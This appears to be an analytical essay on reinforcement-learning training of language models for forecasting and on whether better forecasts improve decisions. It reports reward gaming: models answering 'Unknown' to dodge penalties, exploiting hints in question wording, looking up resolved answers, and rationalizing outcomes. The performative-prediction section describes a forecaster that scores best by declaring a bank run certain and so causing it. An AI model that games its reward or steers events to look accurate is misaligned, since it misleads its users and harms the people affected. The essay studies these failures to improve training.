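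Filtering the questions mattered a great deal. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints in the wording. A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 questions with only the hints removed. The researchers got about one good question from every five articles, so ten million questions would take about 48 million articles. Epochal's archive is easily large enough for that, provided the company can filter equally well.

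News articles also sometimes report an event late. If an article from 20 March describes a decision made on 12 March, an agent asked to forecast that decision as of 15 March may be able to look up the answer. Chandak and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the model only articles from at least a month before the recorded resolution date.

Other researchers train on questions whose answers are not yet known. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes questions that readers of about 800 websites would ask, with answers due in three to seven days. The researchers also use questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, but only those that resolve after the training run, so the model being trained cannot look up the outcome.

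#### Making and scoring attempts

The model then attempts each question. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the model reads the question and some news headlines from before the forecasting date, reasons in writing and gives a probability. Afifi and colleagues have the model do its own research. Over up to ten turns, it can search the web up to three times, read pages, and look up financial figures and old versions of Wikipedia articles. Filters are meant to remove anything from after the forecasting date.

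The outcome reward is usually the Brier score with a minus sign:

*r* = −(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Turtel and colleagues give a reward of −1, the worst possible, when the model fails to state a probability. Afifi and colleagues add 1 to the formula, so a forecast of 50% always earns 0.75, and they give 0.55 for no forecast at all. An agent with no idea of the answer therefore does better by saying 50% than by giving up.

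Open-ended questions need a different reward, because the model has to name an answer as well as state its confidence, *q*. The version of the Brier score that Chandak and colleagues use gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. With this reward alone, the trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving that guess with 10% confidence scores 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". The researchers therefore added a bonus of 1 for every correct answer, which raises the average to 0.11. The model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. The bonus doesn't depend on *q*, so stating an honest confidence still gives the highest average reward.

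#### Updating the model

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as does Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the method compares their rewards. The advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) ÷ *σ*,

where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation of its rewards. Attempts with a positive advantage did better than the rest of the group. Training then adjusts the model to increase

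average of min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*) − *βD*.

Here *ρ* is the updated model's probability of writing a given token divided by the old model's. If *A* is positive, making that token more likely increases the total. The clip function limits *ρ* to a narrow range. With *ε* at 0.2, as in Turtel and colleagues' experiment, raising such a token's probability from 50% to 60% increases the total, but raising it further adds nothing more. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, and *β* sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

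Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an excellent search leads to a forecast of 90% and the event then doesn't happen, the update makes both the search and the forecast less likely.

Dividing by *σ* causes a further problem in forecasting. Suppose a model forecasts 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in four attempts at each of many questions about events with a true chance of 0.8. The table shows each forecast's average advantage.

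| Forecast | *r* − *μ* if the event happens | *r* − *μ* if it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing by *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 | −0.94 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 | −0.11 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.015 | +0.42 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 | +0.64 |

Without the division, the Brier score gives the honest forecast of 0.8 the highest average. The division shrinks the rare large penalty that should discourage exaggeration, so a forecast of 0.9 has the highest average instead.

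Turtel and colleagues saw the effect in practice. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The model's output described this as very unlikely and then gave a probability of zero. When the researchers stopped dividing by *σ*, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish. They then added penalties for such text. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of comparing attempts within a group.

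### Why one outcome can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose an event with a true chance of 0.9 doesn't happen. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.81, while a forecast of 0.2 has a loss of 0.04. If the model made both forecasts on the same training question, the update makes it more likely to reason its way to 0.2, even though 0.9 was the correct probability.

This happens on one such question in ten. On the other nine, the forecast of 0.9 loses 0.01 and the forecast of 0.2 loses 0.64. Over many questions the average losses are 0.09 and 0.58, so training will favour the better forecast. More attempts at the same question don't reduce the noise, because they are all scored against the same outcome. Repeating the question later is worse, because the model learns the answer. Turtel and colleagues found that training on their questions more than once led to severe overfitting, so they used each question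 once.

The closer two forecasts are, the more questions it takes to tell which is more accurate. Afifi and colleagues updated their model after every 64 questions, with eight attempts at each. If every event in such a batch has a true chance of 0.9, then in about one batch in ten, at least ten of the events won't happen, and a forecast of 0.8 will score better than 0.9. Over all 33 batches combined, 0.8 would almost never score better. This assumes the events are independent. If they share a cause, it takes more questions for chance to average out.

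Another way to reduce the noise is to reward the model for matching the market price. If the price is 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 gets the full reward whether or not the event happens. In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, ivy0 found that this made training more stable but introduced limits and biases. An obvious limit is that a model that learns to match the price perfectly can only tie with the market. ivy0 switched to real outcomes after building a better practice environment with dated news and old Wikipedia pages.

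### How much the training has helped

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and in a second run added 100,000 questions that a program had written. They then tested it on 1,265 questions with forecasting dates after the last training question had resolved. They used another model to find and exclude questions whose headlines gave away later information. The table shows the results. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and lower is better in both columns.

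| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO, without dividing by *σ* | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax version closed about 39% of the gap between the untrained model and the market, though some of that probably came from combining seven forecasts. The ReMax model trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199, but the later version differed in both the amount of training data and the number of forecasts, so the table doesn't separate their effects.

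The researchers also simulated one small bet on every question. The ReMax model made $52 on bets that cost $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions with a market price between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where prices were closer to 0% or 100%, it did no better than chance. But the untrained model made money too, so part of the profit may have come from the prices. The test excluded only questions with no trading. In a market with very little trading, the last price can be out of date, and nobody may be willing to sell at it.

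Turtel's company, Lightning Rod Labs, later tested a 32-billion-parameter model on live Polymarket questions and announced that it had beaten frontier models, which is an easier standard than beating the market. The company used questions that were open on 25 July, were due to resolve within a month and had at least $1,000 of trading. It left out questions priced below 5% or above 95%, since many of them were effectively settled.

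Mantic started with a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with Mantic, reports that training raised the model's score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), level with the best general models at the time. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of similar questions had resolved yes, and predicting that probability for every question would have scored 22.3. Training increased the model's lead over this simple rule by about 44%.

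Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 302 open-ended questions about events between May and August 2025. They took the test questions from different news outlets than the training questions, so the model couldn't succeed by learning patterns in one newspaper's coverage. The trained model got a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times its size.

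They also trained an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on different numbers of questions. Its accuracy kept rising as the number grew, eventually by 25 percentage points. That supports Epochal's plan to train on far more questions than anyone has used before. But this Llama model had never had reinforcement learning, so any such training might have produced some of the improvement.

The closest experiment to Epochal's plan is probably Perplexity's. In November 2026 it trained an agent to forecast using its archive of web pages. The agent's score rose from 0.77 to 0.80 (higher is better), compared with 0.79 for the market baseline. Ruling out luck as the reason for a 0.01 lead would take a large test. Perplexity also trained a version on the live web, where a search can find the answers to resolved questions, so the reward favours looking them up. If that version forecast new events just as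 well, hiding the future during training would have gained little.

#### Training on tomorrow's events

A model can also train on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected questions from 72 websites, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F on a given day. At 8 p.m. each day, the model researched 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The system saved its work, looked up the outcomes about 24 hours later, calculated the rewards and updated the model. After eight days, three small models trained this way had become more accurate and better calibrated.

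On a typical evening, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find answers to them. At that rate, eight days of training used about 2,600 questions. The discarded questions included some about events that organisers had postponed or cancelled, so the model may have had little practice at forecasting delays, which good forecasters take seriously.

The researchers didn't block the agents from looking up prediction markets, so part of what the models learned may have been to find the odds and copy them. A live system like this also gives a model only one day of experience per day.

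### Does the order of the days matter?

Epochal wants to train its AI on past events in order, one day at a time. Turtel and colleagues trained a model in date order, which prevents it from learning an outcome in April and then using it to answer a question from March. But Chandak and colleagues compared date order with random order and found no notable difference.

This result weakens the idea that a model becomes wise by encountering events in sequence, although the experiment was small. Its questions resolved over only 16 months, and each came from a different article, so learning one answer would seldom help with another. So far, these experiments have treated each question as a separate exercise, which a model can do in any order. Order might matter more if a single exercise lasted months and the agent had to keep revising its view of a war or a company as news came in.

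### Calibration, research or understanding?

#### Better calibration

Some of the improvement comes from models learning to state their confidence more accurately. Better calibration was the main gain when Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones, without showing it the market price. Its calibration error fell 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. The model had also failed to submit a forecast on about a fifth of the questions before training, but it nearly always submitted one afterwards.

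The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about a twentieth of the cost. With 265 questions, luck could easily explain that difference. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than the trained model and all four frontier models in the test. The market price scored 0.189. The questions were difficult because the researchers chose ones on which the market price was still between 10% and 90%. Even so, the result shows that a model can score better than others mainly by being less overconfident.

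A developer could improve calibration with less compute by keeping the original model and adjusting its forecasts with a simple formula fitted to the same 2,113 questions. Comparing these adjusted forecasts with the trained model's would show how much the training had added beyond calibration.

Turtel and colleagues' figures suggest that their model learned more than calibration. If the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was the same size at every level of confidence, better calibration lowered the Brier score by 0.089² − 0.062², or about 0.004, which is a sixth of the total improvement of 0.025. Calibration's share could be larger if the gaps were uneven. The rest came from distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, with some help from combining seven forecasts.

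#### Better research

Training can also improve how a model uses evidence. Afifi and colleagues report that Mantic's training added about 7 points when the model had research to read and 3 when it didn't. The 4-point difference suggests that the model learned to interpret what it read. But Mantic had collected the research beforehand, so the training couldn't improve the searches.

Afifi and colleagues included searching in the training to fill that gap. Training reduced the average number of attempted searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25, which they interpret as better discipline. But the system allowed only three searches per question, so an average of 3.8 must include wasted attempts, and some of the drop may just mean that the model learned the limit. In a separate run without web search, training reduced the calibration error by 39%, so learning to search can't have been necessary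 for the main gain.

In one of their published examples, the trained model does poor research but gets a good score. The question, set on 11 June 2026, was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. A search returned an August 2024 article about that year's presidential election, and the leak filter blocked both pages the model tried to open. The model then reasoned about Trump's "current campaign positions", as if the 2024 election hadn't happened yet. It forecast 20%, the meeting didn't happen, and its penalty was only 0.04. If this had been a training question, the update could have reinforced the same error about the date.

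#### Better understanding

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can produce "outcome-rationalizing reasoning", in which the model learns to write explanations that lead to whatever happened, even if no sensible person would have found them convincing beforehand. Some developers therefore grade the research process. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* rewards a model using a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. Han and colleagues object that such rewards are only indirectly connected to accurate forecasts. Outcomes could also in principle reward a method that nobody had thought of, which a rubric can't do because it only rewards what its writer already considers good research.

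Another way to look for understanding is to check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning should give her a 30% chance of not winning. Chandak and colleagues tested forecasts of events up to 2028 and found that training reduced one measure of inconsistency by 44% and another by 19%. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same project, gives smaller overall reductions of 15% and 4%.

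The post also reports that training made the model much better at avoiding the error of giving two events together a higher chance than one of them alone, cutting violations by 75% on one measure. But on the same measure, its forecasts for an event and its opposite became 46% more inconsistent. A model that had formed a clearer picture of the world should have improved on both. This suggests that it learned habits that help with the kinds of question it practised.

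### Does forecasting practice improve other abilities?

If forecasting requires understanding the world, as Epochal maintains, a model that learns to forecast should improve at other things too. There is good evidence that the skill carries over to other kinds of forecasting. Han and colleagues trained their models only on yes-or-no questions, but the models also improved on a mixed test that included multiple-choice and numeric questions. On some days, the trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search. The gains appeared in most subject areas.

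Some of the benefit extends beyond forecasting. Chandak and colleagues tested their trained model, without news articles, on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy better on all three. They suggest using this to reduce made-up answers, for example by having the model say it doesn't know when its confidence is below 10%.

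That would make a model more trustworthy, but Epochal's thesis needs a larger benefit. A student who learns to mark which exam answers are guesses has gained a useful skill but doesn't get more answers right. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports the finding in its title, which suggests that scientific reasoning and forecasting are partly separate abilities. Forecasting practice might still improve reasoning, but that would need its own evidence.

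Researchers could test Epochal's thesis directly by training one copy of a model on forecasting questions and another on maths and code, using the same amount of computing power. They would then give both copies a kind of work that neither had practised, such as finding out why a factory has started producing more faulty parts. Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that the copy trained on forecasting would be better at judging how likely its diagnosis was to be right. To support the thesis, it would also have to find the cause more often than the other copy.

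## Is every decision a prediction?

Someone who works out why a factory is producing faulty parts still has to decide whether to stop the production line. Epochal expects superhuman forecasting to reshape nearly every industry because "every decision is a prediction", and it plans to build a model to help people decide. The model's usefulness would depend on how much of a decision a forecast can settle.

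### What a forecast contributes

Decision theorists usually compare options by their expected utility. For an option *a*, this is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the person takes option *a*, and *U*(*o*) is how much that outcome is worth to them. The best option is the one with the highest total. To use the formula, a person needs a list of options, a probability for each outcome under each option, and a value for each outcome. A forecaster supplies only the probabilities.

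Suppose a manufacturer's supplier delivers late 30% of the time. A late delivery costs the manufacturer $100,000, and a backup order that prevents the loss costs $40,000. Knowing only the 30% figure, the manufacturer should not place backup orders, because its expected loss is $30,000 per delivery. Now suppose it hires a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 90% chance of lateness to a quarter of the deliveries and 10% to the rest. The manufacturer places backup orders only for the risky quarter, and its average cost falls to $17,500 per delivery.

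A hospital that uses the same supplier would lose $1 million from a late delivery, so it should place a backup order whenever the chance of lateness is above 4%. It orders a backup every time, with or without the forecaster, so it saves nothing from the same excellent forecasts that save the manufacturer $12,500 per delivery. To help the hospital, a forecaster would have to pick out deliveries with less than a 4% chance of being late.

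Neither buyer has considered asking the supplier to send half the goods a week early, which might be cheaper than a backup order. Decision theory doesn't help them think of this option, because it usually takes the options as given. *Decision and foreknowledge*, for example, begins its account of causal decision theory with a collection of available acts. A forecaster can estimate how well an early shipment would work, but only after somebody has thought of it.

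### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction. They use "judgement" to mean working out what outcomes are worth. In their model, a person chooses between a safe action, which has the same payoff whatever happens, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Working out the risky action's payoff takes mental effort for each possible state.

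They find that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult, so improving one makes the other more valuable. In the hospital example, knowing there is a 3% chance of a late delivery is little use to an administrator who hasn't worked out how bad a cancelled operation is compared with spending $40,000. Working that out precisely is also little use if every delivery looks equally risky.

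In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the same economists show that as prediction improves, people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. They also show that better prediction lets people take riskier decisions, which could make outcomes more variable. For example, a manufacturer that trusts its forecaster might stop keeping spare parts. It would save money in most months but lose far more in the month when the forecast was wrong.

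A defender of Epochal could reply that judging an outcome is a prediction, because the administrator can forecast how satisfied she would be with each outcome a year later. That works reasonably well for choosing a holiday. But in a hospital, somebody has to decide how much the patients' interests count against the taxpayers', and a perfect forecast of everyone's feelings wouldn't settle that question.

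Predicting a choice is also different from making it. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) recalls a familiar philosophical example, Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't, because he always puts things off. An editor could use that prediction to find another reviewer. The professor still has to decide whether to write the review, and treating his own forecast as the answer would be making an excuse.

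Deciding therefore involves more than predicting, so Epochal's claim that every decision is a prediction is false if taken strictly. The looser claim that every decision depends on some prediction is much more plausible, but those predictions are often harder to make and grade than ordinary forecasts.

### What will happen and what an action would cause

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. One policymaker faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is all the second policymaker needs, while the first has to know whether dancing causes rain. They write the effect of an action *X* on the payoff *π* as

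d*π*/d*X* = ∂*π*/∂*X* + (∂*π*/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*),

where *Y* is the amount of rain. The term ∂*π*/∂*X* is the action's direct effect on the payoff. For an umbrella, this depends on whether it rains, so the policymaker needs a prediction. The factor ∂*Y*/∂*X* is the action's effect on the rain, which is zero for an umbrella. A rain dance has no direct effect on the payoff, so its whole value depends on ∂*Y*/∂*X*. Even a perfect weather forecast contains no estimate of that.

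A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins the next election. Alexander notes that FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell this as a feature, and warns that it can mislead. A bad economy can bring the opposition to power and then continue under the new government, so the forecast can show a high chance of recession even if the opposition's win wouldn't cause one.

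Suppose an election is a year away, and the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong by polling day. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 20% chance if it is strong. The table shows the chance of a recession in the year after the election.

| Economy on polling day | If the governing party wins | If the opposition wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 50% |
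| Strong | 20% | 10% |
| Not yet known | 28% | 42% |

An opposition victory lowers the chance of a recession by 10 percentage points whether the economy is weak or strong. Yet the conditional forecasts in the last row, though accurate, make the opposition look worse, because most of its victories happen when the economy is already weak. A voter who followed them would choose the governing party and make a recession more likely. The voter needs the chance of a recession under each party with weak and strong economies weighted equally, which is 40% for the governing party and 30% for the opposition.

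A forecaster who gave the misleading answers to the two conditional questions, 28% and 42%, would get a Brier score 0.0144 better on average than one who answered 40% and 30%. Training a model on how such questions resolved would therefore teach it to give the answer that misleads the voter.

Waiting until polling day, when everyone can see the state of the economy, would fix this example. Other common causes might remain, such as layoffs that voters have noticed but official statistics don't yet show. Alexander describes a more general remedy: forecast every combination of the relevant background facts and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI. The list of facts has to include every important common cause and leave out anything the election changes, since holding next year's budget fixed,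 for example, would hide part of the winner's effect.

AI systems have had trouble even with ordinary conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's article, they did significantly worse on these than on standard questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the idea. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute studies causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

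A replay of history in Time Portal shows only the outcome of the option people took, so Epochal couldn't grade a forecast of what rescuing Lehman Brothers would have done to the economy. Bail decisions have the same problem, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that getting value from predictions requires unbiased estimates of what the other decision would have led to.

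Epochal could fill part of this gap with questions about past experiments. If researchers gave a drug to a random half of their patients, the question of which half did better is about causation and has a recorded answer. Thirty years of the web should include reports of thousands of such trials in medicine, education and online advertising. A model that practised on them might learn a lot about when treatments work, but it would learn much less about bank rescues, because no government assigns those at random.

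### Forecasts that change events

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the rain. Researchers call a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and it fills up.

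In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome after someone publishes the forecast *p*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If *R* has no sudden jumps, its graph must meet the line *R*(*p*) = *p* somewhere, because it starts at or above that line and ends at or below it. At that point, the forecast comes true even though everyone has read it.

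Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. If *θ* stands for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that result from using it, then its performative risk is

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)),

which is its average error on data it has helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to those data, so that retraining wouldn't improve it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can reduce this risk by learning to predict people as they are, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

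#### A bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published chance is *p*, the true chance becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

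The part after the minus sign is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is self-fulfilling. But the 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper keeps revising its figure to match how readers have just reacted, the figure will drift towards 10% if it starts below 60% and towards 90% if it starts above. In practice, that leaves two self-fulfilling forecasts, one in which the bank will probably survive and one in which it probably won't.

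Almost everyone would prefer the 10% forecast, but the Brier score doesn't. The table applies the score to the formula for *f*.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts get the same score because events with a 10% chance are as predictable as events with a 90% chance. A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. This slightly overstates the danger, but it scares enough customers to make the outcome very predictable. The highest-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate and disastrous for the bank, even though the score is proper.

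This can happen because the usual guarantee that honest forecasts get the best expected score assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper by McCarthy states this assumption explicitly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass demanding calibration tests and still have the highest possible performative risk. In the bank example, the 60% forecast is perfectly calibrated but gets nearly the worst possible score.

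Different scoring rules can help. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, some rules can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the true chance as the designer likes. But those rules make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others, and no rule can keep the forecast that close for questions with three or more outcomes. An honest newspaper would still have to choose between publishing 10% and publishing 90%, which means deciding what should happen to the bank.

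An AI trained only on replayed history gets no practice at influencing events, and Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that it may not learn to account for the effects of its own forecasts. They think this would probably be safer than an AI that picks whichever forecast will score best. However, the AI trained on history could still settle on 90% because its first estimate happened to be pessimistic. The danger also grows as a forecaster becomes more successful, because one that every investor consults might cause a bank run, while one with a few hundred readers can't.

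Doctors can face a similar problem. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that patients with a certain kind of tumour will die soon even with treatment, so doctors stop treating them. The patients die, and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* recommends judging such models mainly by how they change treatment and patients' health, rather than by their accuracy.

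### Where better forecasts would help most

Epochal's best reply is that many expensive decisions are like the umbrella decision. The options are obvious, people roughly agree on what they want, and the decision has little effect on what they need to forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues list lenders judging whether borrowers will repay, officials choosing which premises to inspect, and schools trying to identify the best teachers. Chalfin et al. treat hiring teachers and police officers the same way.

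The most detailed example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it is worth having only if the patient lives long enough to benefit. Among 98,090 American Medicare patients who had one in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. The researchers built a statistical model from the insurance records of two-thirds of these patients to predict who would die in that period, then tested it on the rest. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused.

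They estimated that reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or more than three for every futile operation avoided. A better forecast would improve that ratio, but someone would still have to judge what ratio is acceptable.

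Better predictions could also improve bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports that using a machine's predictions could reduce every category of crime while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. A key problem was that judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative. These gains came from models built for one type of decision and trained on many thousands of similar cases. Epochal wants a single model that can help with almost any decision, including ones with few precedents.

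General AI forecasters do have a large price advantage. In July 2026, Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Five minutes later, it gave him 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement suggests that a small charity can now buy roughly the kind of forecast that only a few institutions used to buy, though it doesn't show that the estimates are right. AI forecasters may not need superhuman accuracy to have a big economic effect. A company that makes ten thousand small purchasing decisions a year could easily spend $8 on a forecast for each one, but it could never hire superforecasters for them all.

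The most striking reports of AI forecasts leading to better choices come from trading. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is consistent with the finding that no system on ForecastBench convincingly beat the market price overall, because a trader can skip correctly priced contracts and bet on the rest. But trading is about as close as a decision gets to pure prediction. The options are to buy, sell or do nothing, the value of each outcome is an amount of money, and a small bet hardly affects the event. Success at trading is therefore weak evidence that an AI could help a hospital set priorities.

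For decisions like the hospital's, a better test would be to give AI forecasts to a random half of a company's purchasing managers and compare what late deliveries cost each group. Measuring only whether the managers' own forecasts improved would not show when a better forecast changes no decision. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) says that working through possible futures together makes experts and decision makers think in a structured way, and he thinks people could lose this benefit if they only buy the final number. Measuring only the managers' forecasts would miss that loss too. Harford cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

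People may also ignore good forecasts, and Alexander offers himself as an example. He asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement was spending heavily on. They gave 1% and 2.2%, and he kept supporting it, which he describes as rejecting the forecasters the first time they challenged his worldview. But he could have accepted both estimates and still supported the treaty. A 1% chance can justify a campaign if the treaty would be valuable enough. The most important question is how much the campaign would raise that chance, which he hadn't asked the forecasters.
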